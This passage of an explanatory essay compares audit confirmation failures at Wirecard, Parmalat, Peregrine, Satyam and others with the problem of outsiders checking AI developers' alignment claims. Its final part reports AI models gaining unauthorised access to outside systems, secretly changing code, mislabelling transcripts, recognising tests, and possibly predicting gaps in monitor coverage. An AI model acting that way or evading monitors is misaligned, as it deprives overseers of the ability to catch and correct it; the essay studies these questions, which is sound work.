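This explanation has some merit, because Citadelle was the supposed account holder and neither Wirecard nor EY could demand that OCBC disclose the balance. But Singapore's banking law lets a bank disclose a customer's information if the customer agrees in writing. EY could have asked Citadelle to give its permission and to have OCBC reply directly to EY. An honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse, since its client's audit depended on the answer. A refusal would have been evidence against the claimed balance, as would a reply from OCBC that it could find no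 such account.

EY also had reason to question Citadelle's reliability. KPMG asked Wirecard for evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability, finances or possible conflicts of interest before appointing it, and received none. Wirecard did not have the trustee's annual accounts for 2016 to 2018, although the trustee was supposedly looking after around €1 billion. An auditor who looked into the relationship might have found the commercial ties that the Singapore court later identified as the motive for the false letters.

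### What reporters and KPMG found

Reporters from the FT had internal documents that named 34 customers of one partner firm, so they contacted the companies. In October 2019 they reported that 15 had never heard of the partner and that eight had shut down by the time their names appeared beside monthly figures in 2017. This was a rough version of external confirmation through a channel that neither Wirecard nor its trustee controlled.

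Wirecard replied that the names were labels for clusters of customers, each containing hundreds of genuine merchants. KPMG looked up the eight companies and found that seven might have closed or become inactive by 2017. KPMG asked Wirecard for the names of the real customers behind the labels for 2016 to 2018 but never received them.

The supervisory board had hired KPMG on 31 October 2019, after press allegations about Wirecard's accounts, to conduct a forensic investigation rather than repeat the audit. KPMG tried to trace chains of transactions back to their origin. It reported on 27 April 2020 that it could not say whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed.

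The partners had supposedly paid about €1.085 billion over those three years. KPMG traced €85 million of this, about 8%, to bank statements. For the remaining €1 billion or so, it had only the trustee's letters. KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the Singapore bank "absolutely necessary" as proof, but Wirecard did not supply them and said the trustee no longer answered its requests. The €85 million had gone into accounts at Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary, so even those bank statements did not come from an independent source.

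Most of the other material had similar limits. Wirecard supplied some documents months late and others not at all. Nearly everything arrived as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. Late in the investigation, Wirecard handed over more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements for that month and found differences of at most 0.017%. This match did not show that the sales were real, because KPMG had not yet asked any merchants to confirm the transactions or traced the resulting payments to a bank account.

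KPMG also questioned whether Wirecard should have described the escrow money as cash. Wirecard could not withdraw it freely without putting up other collateral, and in 2016 it would have needed the partner's consent. Wirecard produced a draft expert opinion defending its treatment, and KPMG accepted that the accounting rules left room for interpretation. The description would have been open to question even if the money had existed.

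### The Philippine confirmations

Wirecard's story had changed by the time KPMG investigated. It told KPMG that the trustee had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019 and recommended an Asian law firm as its successor. The money had supposedly moved to accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Wirecard gave KPMG no evidence that anyone had vetted the law firm. The management board's resolution appointing it was dated 20 February 2020, about three months after the trustee relationship had moved.

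Copies of statements for these new accounts showed opening deposits of €1,000 and then larger transfers on 16 December 2019. The accounts were in the law firm's name, and KPMG could not link the money to the partners or to any sales. The transfers should have been a good opportunity to verify the old balance, because a bank in Singapore that had sent €1 billion or more would have had a record of it. But KPMG received no statements for the old accounts.

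On 4 March 2020, KPMG's staff visited the banks. An employee at a branch of one of them told the staff that it was holding the money for Wirecard. Written confirmations followed, dated 16 and 17 March and addressed to EY, which named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money. EY gave KPMG scans of the confirmations.

KPMG did not accept these as proof. It wanted the banks to reply to it directly, through the "neutral offices" that normally handle such inquiries, but said that the spread of the coronavirus had prevented this. It therefore could not conclusively assess whether the confirmations were reliable. KPMG was right to want replies from a central office, which answers from the bank's records and has less to do with the customer. A branch employee can be mistaken or dishonest, and a visitor cannot tell.

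KPMG also noticed that the confirmed balances at one bank were €1,000 lower than the statements suggested. Its informants explained that the €1,000 was the law firm's own opening deposit, so the bank had left it out of Wirecard's balance. This accounted for the whole difference but did not show that the documents were genuine.

In June 2020 the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, said Wirecard was not their client and the documents were forgeries. The Philippine central bank said none of the missing money had entered the country's financial system. Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work* reports that Wirecard then acknowledged that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. It owed creditors almost $4 billion, and half of its revenue and most of its profits had been fictitious. The forged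 bank confirmations were exposed after about three months, whereas the trustee's letters had supported the accounts for years.

### Did the fraud defeat the rule, or did EY misapply it?

EY described the affair as a sophisticated global fraud. On that view, EY did what confirmation requires by writing to an outside party and getting written replies. The replies were false because the outside party was in on the scheme, which no auditor could have prevented. The events of 2020 give this defence some weight. By then the fraudsters had documents in the names of two banks, and KPMG had found a bank employee willing to vouch for the money. If EY had asked for bank documents in 2017 and accepted whatever the trustee forwarded, it might have received forgeries then too, since Bellenhaus testified that he was making fake bank statements in those years.

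The case that EY misapplied the rule is stronger, at least for the audits of 2015 to 2018. Citadelle could say who it held the money for, but OCBC's ledger would have shown whether the money existed, and letters from people at Wirecard or Citadelle could not change that ledger. A reply from the bank's central office, through a channel that neither company controlled, would very probably have exposed the fraud, as the Philippine banks' replies did in 2020.

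The 2016 episode also counts against EY's defence. The confirmation procedure worked at first, because EY asked the trustee whether it held the money and the trustee truthfully said no. EY then took the contradiction to Wirecard, which had the most to gain from explaining it away. The significance of the email exchange was harder to see in 2016 than it is now, because the amount was €150 million and Wirecard was a respected company. That excuse became weaker after January 2019, when the FT began publishing allegations of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore subsidiaries. EY carried out extra procedures in response during its audit of the 2018 accounts, but it still gave those accounts a clean opinion.

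A 2021 review for the German parliament concluded that EY had missed signs of fraud risk, failed to follow professional guidelines and relied on executives' verbal assurances on several key questions. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, sanctioned EY. It considered breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard and Wirecard Bank "as proven", according to GRIP's *EY banned and fined by German regulator over Wirecard work*.

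APAS fined EY €500,000 and five current and former employees between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred EY from taking on new public-interest audit clients for two years but let it renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. In a review published in April 2024, APAS described "grave" and "repeated" violations in EY's audit work and quality control, according to PYMNTS. People with direct knowledge of the investigation told the FT that APAS regarded the audits as at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent.

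EY dropped its appeal in March 2024, saying that it did not agree with all of the findings but wanted to bring the proceedings to a close. It has also said that it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner. The regulator's findings concern the audits as a whole, so they do not show how much the missing request to OCBC was to blame. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the Munich trial, said in court that EY "could have handled it differently" and that the fraud would then have come to light more than a year earlier. EY is not a defendant in that trial, so his remark is not a ruling on its liability.

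A stricter duty to confirm cash might not have been enough by itself. The American standard AS 2310 requires confirmation from the third party that holds the cash, and an auditor might have accepted a letter from Citadelle as meeting that requirement. The auditor's judgement about which outside party knew whether the cash existed, and what that party stood to gain, would have mattered more.

### What the courts have decided

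The Singapore court has gone furthest, convicting Shanmugaratnam and O'Sullivan on 22 September 2025 after a 26-day trial and sentencing them on 6 January 2026. Shanmugaratnam received ten years in prison for the 13 false letters, and O'Sullivan received six and a half years for instigating five of them. Both men have said they will appeal against their convictions and sentences.

Investors' claims against EY remain open. German law caps an auditor's liability in a case like this at €4 million unless it acted with criminal intent, so people inside EY were relieved by the regulator's conclusion. APAS had told Munich prosecutors in 2020 about possible criminal conduct, and the prosecutors opened investigations of current and former EY partners. In April 2024 the prosecutors said the investigations were continuing.

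In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a February 2025 ruling that had dampened thousands of shareholders' hopes of compensation from EY, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). The case was a model proceeding, in which a court decides questions common to many lawsuits. The judges held it inadmissible as far as EY was concerned, which leaves open whether EY's audits were adequate. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the decision and want to resume the individual lawsuits that courts had suspended.

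Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with Bellenhaus and von Erffa. The charges include falsifying the group's balance sheets and cheating lenders out of about €3 billion, according to DW's *Wirecard fraud trial begins in Germany* (2022). Prosecutors allege that management invented vast sums of revenue. Braun denies wrongdoing and says that others ran a shadow operation without his knowledge (Insurance Journal, 2022). He blames Marsalek, who is still a fugitive, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

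By April 2026 the five judges had heard more than 220 witnesses, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026). In September they called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported. That indicated their thinking, but they have not yet convicted or acquitted any of the three men.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reports that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings. The judges may also rule on whether to believe Bellenhaus's claim that he wrote the trustee's later confirmations himself.

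## In what other ways have confirmations failed, and how often do they work?

The Wirecard fraud involved forged bank documents, a dishonest trustee and a truthful reply that the auditor let the company explain away. Several other confirmation frauds were simpler, so it is easier to see which step failed and what would have caught the fraud.

### Forged replies

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, reported €4.2 billion in cash and similar assets in 2003. Almost all of it was fictitious. According to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's summary of its complaint, €3.95 billion was supposedly in a Bank of America account in New York, held in the name of Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

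Parmalat's managers used Bonlat to hide losses. They recorded invented transactions there, including a sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to Cuba, and then needed a bank account to hold the supposed proceeds. According to Storelli's law review article *Corporate Governance Failures*, former finance chief Fausto Tonna testified that they picked Bank of America at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

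Grant Thornton, the auditor of Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat, accepted a forged confirmation, dated 6 March 2003, of the group's largest cash holding and certified Bonlat's 2002 accounts. Deloitte was by then the group's auditor, because Italian law required companies to change auditors every nine years. But Parmalat had kept Grant Thornton for most of its offshore subsidiaries, and Deloitte relied heavily on its work there, including its judgement of the confirmation.

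The fraud began to come to light on 31 October 2003, when Deloitte announced that it could not certify the accounts because it lacked information about a different investment, a Cayman fund called Epicurum. Under pressure from Consob, Italy's securities regulator, Grant Thornton then wrote to Bank of America. The bank answered that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the March document was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. The Taipei Times (2003) dates this reply to 17 December, and Storelli dates it to 9 December. Parmalat admitted on 19 December that the money did not exist.

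The request that exposed the fraud in December would very probably have exposed it in March too. An auditor who finds the bank's address independently, writes to it and receives the answer directly does not need to be good at spotting forgeries. There was also reason to look harder at the cash, because investors were already wondering in 2002 why a company with €1.4 billion in cash was borrowing at 6%.

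Parmalat executives testified that the Grant Thornton partners in charge of the audit knew about the fraud and helped set it up. The partners denied this. If the executives were telling the truth, the forged letter did not deceive those partners, and a stricter confirmation rule would not have changed what they did. Deloitte could still have protected itself by asking Bank of America directly.

### Requests that go through the company

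Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker in Iowa. American futures brokers must keep customers' money separate from their own, and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, checks the balances with the banks. In July 2012 Peregrine told the NFA that it held more than $220 million of customers' money, but according to a complaint by the federal futures regulator, the CFTC (2012), it held about $5.1 million.

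Peregrine's owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, opened a post-office box in 2006 to intercept confirmation requests, a method he described in a written confession summarised in Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012). Peregrine's outside auditor, an accountant who practised alone, let the company's staff prepare the request, choose the recipient and supply the envelope. She posted the request herself, but to Wasendorf's box, and he sent it back with a bank employee's forged signature, according to the CFTC (2013). The regulator permanently barred her from practising before it.

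The NFA made a similar mistake without the staff's involvement. It took the post-office box number from a letter that appeared to come from Peregrine's bank, US Bank, and mailed its own confirmation requests to that box in 2010 and 2011. The NFA's president told a Senate committee that banks often use post-office boxes to manage the volume of such requests (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). This explains why the address did not look odd, but the NFA still needed to check that the box belonged to the bank, which it could have done by calling the bank on a number that Peregrine had not supplied.

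Wasendorf could also forge the supporting evidence. Only he had access to Peregrine's original bank statements, and some NFA examiners did not know this, according to an independent review quoted in Finance Magnates' *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report*. Peregrine's staff prepared their daily reconciliations from his forgeries, so an examiner who repeated the reconciliations would have found that everything matched.

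In 2012 the NFA switched to electronic confirmation, which Peregrine had to authorise. Wasendorf authorised it on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day. The NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on a conference call, and the manager gave the true balance. A court later sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

Wasendorf gave up when the switch to electronic confirmation was about to end his control over how Peregrine's bank balances were confirmed. A telephone call revealed the actual balance, though electronic confirmation often gets the credit for exposing the fraud. Fortune's account of his motives comes partly from the founder of Confirmation.com, which sold the electronic service, but the timing is still strong evidence that the switch mattered.

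By July 2013, the NFA and the exchange operator CME were receiving daily reports from banks on more than 2,000 customer accounts and automatically comparing them with the brokers' own reports (Roth, 2013, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*). Because the checks are daily, a broker can no longer prepare for a single annual request. But the comparison would not catch a bank that misreported a balance.

At Satyam, an Indian software and outsourcing company, the auditors left the confirmations to managers. The auditors were from PricewaterhouseCoopers' Indian firms (PW India), whose staff, according to the SEC, routinely let clients send the requests about cash and collect the replies, and rarely questioned what came back. Satyam's managers fabricated scores of bank statements, confirmations and other documents, and invented more than $1 billion of cash and deposits, according to an SEC complaint quoted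 by The Progressive Accountant.

One of the largest balances, 17.8 billion rupees in September 2008, was supposedly at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda. India's securities regulator, SEBI, found that in eight and a half years PW India never asked that branch for an independent confirmation, according to The Quint's *The Undoing of Price Waterhouse in the Satyam Scam Case*. The firm argued that it had carried out checks and that the deposit receipts had looked genuine. An appeals tribunal later lifted SEBI's ban on the firm.

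The fraud at Satyam came to light in January 2009 because its founder and chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed, not because an audit procedure exposed it. If the auditors had posted their own confirmation letters and received the replies directly, they would have had a good chance of finding the fraud years earlier. The PCAOB (2011) and the SEC together fined the Indian audit firms $7.5 million, at the time their largest penalty against a foreign accounting firm.

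### Outside parties who lie

Controlling the channel does not protect an auditor if the person at the other end is willing to lie. US Foodservice, an American food distributor owned by the Dutch grocery group Royal Ahold, inflated its profits by recording promotional allowances that its suppliers did not owe. Suppliers pay these allowances to a distributor for buying and promoting their products.

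The auditors asked the suppliers to confirm the amounts. In complaints filed in 2005, the SEC alleged that US Foodservice staff had urged the suppliers' employees and agents to sign false confirmations. Some of them received side letters assuring them that they did not owe the money. Ahold disclosed the problem in February 2003, during the audit of its 2002 accounts, and said at first that it had overstated earnings by at least $500 million.

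Auditors can ordinarily trust such replies because a supplier would refuse to confirm a debt it did not owe, for fear of having to pay it. The side letters removed that fear, so a salesperson could please a large customer at no apparent cost to the supplier. If the auditors had written to the suppliers' finance departments instead, they would have reached people who had the ledger and less reason to do the distributor a favour. The auditors could also have asked about side agreements, or checked whether the suppliers later paid the amounts they had confirmed.

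In *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*, Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010) reviewed SEC enforcement releases and found several other cases of collusion. The accomplices were suppliers, customers and related parties (people or businesses with ties to the company or its managers). Wirecard's trustee was another such accomplice.

### True answers to the wrong question

A confirming party can also answer honestly and leave the auditor with a false picture. Refco, a large New York commodities broker, announced in October 2005 that a company controlled by its chief executive, Phillip Bennett, owed it about $430 million. Before each reporting date, Refco had lent money to an outside customer, the customer had lent it to Bennett's company, and the company had used it to pay down its debt to Refco. The parties reversed the loans a few days later. On the reporting date, Refco's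 accounts therefore showed a debt owed by the customer in place of the one normally owed by Bennett's company.

An auditor who asked the customer how much it owed on that date would have received a correct answer, because the customer had borrowed the money. It would have been more useful to ask what the customer had done with the money and when it would repay Refco. Statements of the loan account for the weeks on either side of the reporting date would have shown the same short loan repeatedly. Refco said it discovered the debt through an internal review, two months after it had sold shares to the public.

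This failure is hard to prevent with a better confirmation procedure, because auditors have to suspect something before they know what to ask. Even so, Janvrin and colleagues found cases where auditors might have detected a fraud if they had confirmed the terms of significant transactions, or if they had confirmed large cash balances and marketable securities, which some auditors had not done.

### Contradictions that nobody pursues

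In early 2011 the NFA received an accurate reply showing that Peregrine's customer account held less than $10 million, far below what Peregrine had reported. A few days later it received a fax, apparently from US Bank, that put the balance above $200 million. Investigators came to believe that Wasendorf controlled the number the fax came from, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update*. The newspaper's source was anonymous, and it was not clear whether the NFA had followed up the first reply, but the fraud continued for more than a year.

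The NFA had two documents, supposedly from the same bank, that differed by about $200 million, so at least one had to be badly wrong. The second was newer and more convenient, but that did not make it correct. One call to the bank would have settled which figure was right. EY had the same problem with Wirecard's trustee in 2016. In both cases the correction arrived within days, so a quick correction offers little reassurance that the new figure is right.

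Satyam's auditors also had contradictory evidence. The PCAOB cites its case against Price Waterhouse, Bangalore, the PW India firm that signed Satyam's audits, as an example of three failures. The firm did not respond adequately to contradictory evidence from confirmations, did not carry out proper procedures on receivables, and did not keep control of the confirmation process. Auditors who receive genuine replies from some banks can use them to test the papers that the company supplies for the others, but not if they set aside the contradictory replies.

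In 2020 the SEC brought a case against Mancera, EY's Mexican firm, over its audits of the homebuilder Homex. According to the PCAOB, the auditors had not properly evaluated the replies they received about Homex's cash. The SEC had already accused Homex in 2017 of reporting the sale of more than 100,000 homes that it had not built or sold. Its investigators used satellite photographs, which showed bare ground where Homex had reported finished houses. Homex could not alter those photographs, and the companies that took them had no stake in its accounts. The auditors could have found reason for doubt much earlier by resolving the problems with the replies about cash.

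### What research shows about performance

There is little evidence on how often outside parties' direct replies to auditors are right, though auditors trust them. In its mostly qualitative economic analysis of the 2023 confirmation standard, the PCAOB described both the data on auditors' confirmation decisions and the research findings as limited.

A 2008 review by the three researchers who later studied the enforcement releases concluded that confirmations can be effective evidence that a receivable exists, but have limits for many other assertions. The three main obstacles were that few recipients reply, that those who reply make mistakes, and that recipients notice errors in one direction more readily than in the other. The review also found signs, partly anecdotal, that response rates were falling. The PCAOB's staff have since observed that electronic confirmation may affect the rate.

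Researchers can measure how often customers miss errors by sending them confirmation requests with deliberately altered balances and counting how many object. Unlike in an ordinary audit, the researchers know which balances are wrong. The method tests customers' attention but not their honesty, because a customer who overlooks a planted error has no agreement with the company to hide it. Even a perfect detection rate would therefore be little evidence about cases like US Foodservice.

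Customers have more reason to object when a company overstates what they owe than when it understates it. This biases what they report, but the bias usually helps auditors of receivables, who worry mainly about overstatement. Customers have little reason to object, however, when the error benefits them or when a side letter makes it harmless to them.

Confirmation requests can reveal a widespread problem even if each one is unlikely to detect an error. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of customers reply and that half of those with an overstated balance notice the error. Each request about an overstated balance then has a 35% chance of producing an objection. If the auditor's sample contains five such balances, the chance that none of the five customers objects is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one objection is about 88%.

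This arithmetic applies only if the customers' failures are unrelated. That is a fair assumption when customers are careless, but not when one manager controls the address on every request. When nearly all of a company's supposed cash is in one account, as at Parmalat, the auditor has only one request to send.

Bank confirmations have changed more than receivables confirmations. By December 2007, 60% of the 50 largest American banks had adopted secure electronic confirmation, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A 2021 longitudinal study of bank confirmations by the same three researchers found that electronic confirmation had become prevalent. They also argued that American standards did not fully explain how auditors should authenticate electronic requests and replies. Wasendorf's method is much harder to use against banks that reply only through an intermediary.

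Adoption figures do not measure how many false balances the new systems catch. A stronger test would compare the number of misstatements auditors found in similar audits before and after banks switched. It would still miss companies that stopped inventing balances because they expected to be caught.

Regulators' reviews show more clearly what auditors do wrong. PCAOB inspectors found problems with confirmations at large and small firms. Some auditors had not considered checking who sent an electronic reply, and some, years after Satyam, had let company staff help send requests or receive answers. Others had relied on an intermediary without properly evaluating the report on its controls.

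The PCAOB also reviewed the SEC's cases. In some (the PCAOB cites four), the SEC alleged that the auditor had designed the requests badly. More often (the PCAOB cites eight), it alleged that the auditor had failed to evaluate the replies or to do enough further work after an exception, a missing reply or a suspicious one. Janvrin and colleagues also found cases in which auditors had not authenticated replies, and others in which managers had asked them not to confirm particular accounts.

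These findings support spending more effort on replies that look wrong, but they do not show how often confirmation fails. Enforcement cases are a biased sample because they leave out undiscovered frauds, which may involve the most skilful forgeries and the most loyal accomplices. They also leave out managers who decided against inventing a bank balance because the auditor would write to the bank. Careful auditors who were deceived anyway are probably under-represented too, because regulators bring cases against auditors who broke the rules.

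The bias also affects claims about the remedy. The SEC alleged in several cases that proper confirmation might have led auditors to the fraud. That is plausible for Parmalat and Satyam, where the banks were not involved in the deception and would probably have told the truth. It is less certain where the company had accomplices, because a fraudster who expected the auditor to write to the right person might have recruited that person.

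## Which claims about an AI system's alignment could an outsider confirm?

When Grant Thornton finally wrote to Bank of America about Parmalat's cash, the bank could answer from its own records of who held accounts there. An auditor checking a claim about an AI system first has to find out whether anyone outside the developer has comparable records, which depends on what the evidence is and who produces it.

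Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published some detailed examples. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers its models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes and criticises much of the argument.

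### What the evidence consists of, and who produces it

In a behavioural test, a tester gives a model a task and records what it does. For example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models in high-stakes simulations, where some secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. Developers run most of the tests on their own models. Outside evaluators run some too, among them METR, an American nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

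Researchers can also examine a model's internals. A model computes its answers using stored numbers called weights, and researchers look for patterns in the intermediate results, such as one that appears when the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers need the weights to do this, and the leading developers rarely share them, so most of this evidence comes from the developers' own staff.

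Monitoring records cover a model's ordinary work, such as writing code for the developer's engineers. The developer logs what the model reads, writes and does, and a person or another AI system checks some of the logs. Serious findings, such as the model breaking into another organisation's computers, go into an incident log. The developer's staff decide what to log, what to check and what counts as an incident.

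Developers summarise this material for the public in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, and in risk reports, which set out the developer's case that overall risk is at a certain level. The wording of these summaries can matter a great deal. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. An outside reader of the first version could not have checked how much of the system the red team had attacked.

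The tested model also provides evidence through its written reasoning and its answers to questions. Anthropic asked several models, including its strongest, to guess the most important weaknesses of its monitoring. None mentioned certain weaknesses that Anthropic already knew about. This is reassuring if the models answered honestly, but a model that planned to exploit a weakness would also have left it out. An auditor would class such answers as inquiry, which is never enough evidence on its own.

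### AI systems that help to assess their own kind

Claude models already produce much of the evidence about Claude models. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 monitor Anthropic's internal use of its models, including Claude Mythos 5 and the somewhat more capable "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release. Automated tools filter and summarise what the monitors flag, and human researchers read around 50 of the resulting transcripts a week.

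Opus 4.8 also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code. A Mythos model rates Anthropic's training tasks on whether they would reward seeking power, so its ratings can affect what later models learn.

Claude reviewed the report's misalignment section, and Anthropic printed the review there. One of Claude's criticisms was that the company's models might have learned to do well on the measures it uses to assess them. It's somewhat encouraging that a model criticised the case for its own safety. But a model could also have written a criticism that didn't undermine the report's conclusion in order to appear candid.

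Anthropic (2025) has already used an automated auditor for its pilot risk report. The company gave one set of instructions to the AI system that probed the tested model and another to the AI system that judged the results.

In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues found models mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. This does not show that Anthropic's monitors do the same. But if a monitor did mislabel a transcript, the error could carry through to the incident count and the risk report without any human making a false statement.

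### Three questions about each claim

To look for the features that make a bank's reply good evidence, an auditor can ask of each claim about an AI system:

- Does an outside party hold its own record of the fact?
- Did it make that record for its own purposes?
- Can an auditor reach it without the developer?

An outside organisation's record may just repeat what the developer said. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that includes the entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The entry describes Anthropic's own disclosures in an AI-generated summary, so an auditor who cited it as a second source would be counting those disclosures twice.

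The purpose of a record affects how reliable it is. A bank has a reason to keep its ledger accurate, because a false one will eventually lead it to pay out the wrong amount. Wirecard's trustee had no such reason, since it wrote its letters to please a client.

An auditor obtains a record "without the developer" when the developer's staff handle neither the request nor the answer. The outside party that replies may still need the developer's permission, but this is a smaller problem than letting the developer's staff handle the messages, because the auditor will notice if permission is refused.

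| Claim | Does an outside party hold its own record? | Did it make the record for its own purposes? | Can an auditor reach it without the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Often, if the developer rents its computers | Yes, for billing | Usually only with the developer's permission |
| The deployed model is the tested one | Partly: evaluators and customers keep the model's answers | Yes | Yes for a public model, no for an internal one |
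| All test runs were reported | Only for tests that outsiders ran | Yes, for those tests | Yes, for those tests |
| The number of serious incidents | Only for incidents that affected or involved outsiders | Usually, as security or test logs | Yes, if the auditor knows whom to ask |
| The share of internal use that is monitored | No | No record | No |
| The model does not conceal its aims | No | No record | No |

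A developer's claim about how much computing power it used is the closest to a bank balance. A company that rents out computers has to measure how much each customer uses, and it loses money if it undercounts. The figure could help an auditor find out whether a developer trained a larger model than it disclosed, or continued training after the safety tests. But the bill may cover computing for serving customers as well as for training, and the developer may also have used a second supplier or its own machines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, so a developer might well refuse to let the supplier share the figure.

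To check whether the public model is the one it tested, an outside evaluator can repeat its tests and compare the answers with its saved results. Similar answers are evidence that the model has not changed much, though a little extra training could alter rare behaviour without changing those answers. Hardware may eventually offer stronger proof that the models are the same.

The same model can behave differently under different conditions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills in 2026 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. A claim about an AI system's alignment therefore has to cover its safeguards as well as its weights.

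Customers have no answers to compare from a model that a developer uses only internally. Anthropic reviews such models before its staff start using them widely, but according to Mowshowitz, most or all of the evidence at that stage comes from earlier versions of the model.

A developer's claim to have reported all test runs is a completeness assertion, and outsiders can check it only for the runs they conducted themselves. In 9 of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had its own record of these runs and published a report on them, so Anthropic could not have presented the other 34 as the whole test without risking contradiction.

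No outsider could contradict a developer's account of its internal tests. Suppose a model misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, in 9 of 43 runs, and its developer runs the test in batches of ten. If the runs are independent, about one batch in ten will contain no misbehaviour, because (34/43)¹⁰ is roughly 0.1. A developer that ran ten batches and published only the best one could therefore probably report no misbehaviour without falsifying any runs.

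Omissions can also be accidental. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters for chemical and biological risks.

If an AI model breaks into someone's computers, the victim may have security logs of the attack. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed a case of this kind involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim's logs can prove that a developer's count of serious incidents is too low, but not that it is complete, because other victims may not have noticed an attack or may not know that an AI system was responsible. If a model sabotages work inside the developer, there may be no outside victim.

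In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

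Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result makes it less likely that another incident of this kind occurred, but it depends on Claude's judgement, and the scan would have missed sabotage that left no trace of internet access.

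Only the developer knows how much its models are used internally and how much of that use its monitors read. A company that rents computers to the developer could see at most the total amount of computing. The monitored share also depends on which kinds of use are counted. In its August report, Anthropic described one monitor that read all outputs of a certain kind from the most common agent software, and another that read 25% of the potentially impactful actions in common coding tools. For other internal traffic in which models used tools, the rate was 0.2%. Later that month, the company extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

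If a model attempts something harmful in five sessions and a monitor samples 25% of sessions, the chance that the monitor reads at least one attempt is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If the monitor samples 0.2%, the chance is about 1%. This calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which sessions the monitor will read, but Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently informed model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

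An attempt that the monitors read may also go unreported. Mowshowitz notes that the filter between the monitors and the human reviewers cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could pick sessions at random and check what the monitors had done with each. This would be useful, but the auditor would still be inspecting the developer's own records.

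### Why nobody has a ledger of a model's aims

A bank owes its customer the balance in their account, so it has its own reasons to know the amount. No outside party has a similar relation to a model's aims. A customer knows what a model did for them, and an evaluator knows what it did in a test, but neither has a record of what it was trying to achieve.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a hidden property of a particular computation and says that a misaligned computation "need not be observable". A model could scheme during a single step of processing and still produce a harmless-looking answer.

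A model's dispositions must somehow depend on its weights, but nobody can yet look up a model's aims there as a clerk looks up a balance in a ledger. Researchers infer those aims from patterns, and other researchers may dispute the inference. If interpretability, the study of models' internals, became reliable enough, an outsider with the weights could use it to check a developer's claim, though this would still be reperformance rather than confirmation.

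For now, outsiders mostly repeat behavioural tests or design new ones. They learn more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose an honest model passes a test 99% of the time, and a model with hidden aims passes it 90% of the time. A pass divides the odds of hidden aims by only 1.1, whereas a failure multiplies them by ten. Further passes add little evidence if the same skill at hiding its aims lets the model pass every test. A model that recognises a test can also behave well until the test ends.

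Anthropic's case for low risk depends on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the support for this claim comes largely from tests, and that a model with those capabilities might use them to look less capable. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

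### Does deeper access make up for a lack of independence?

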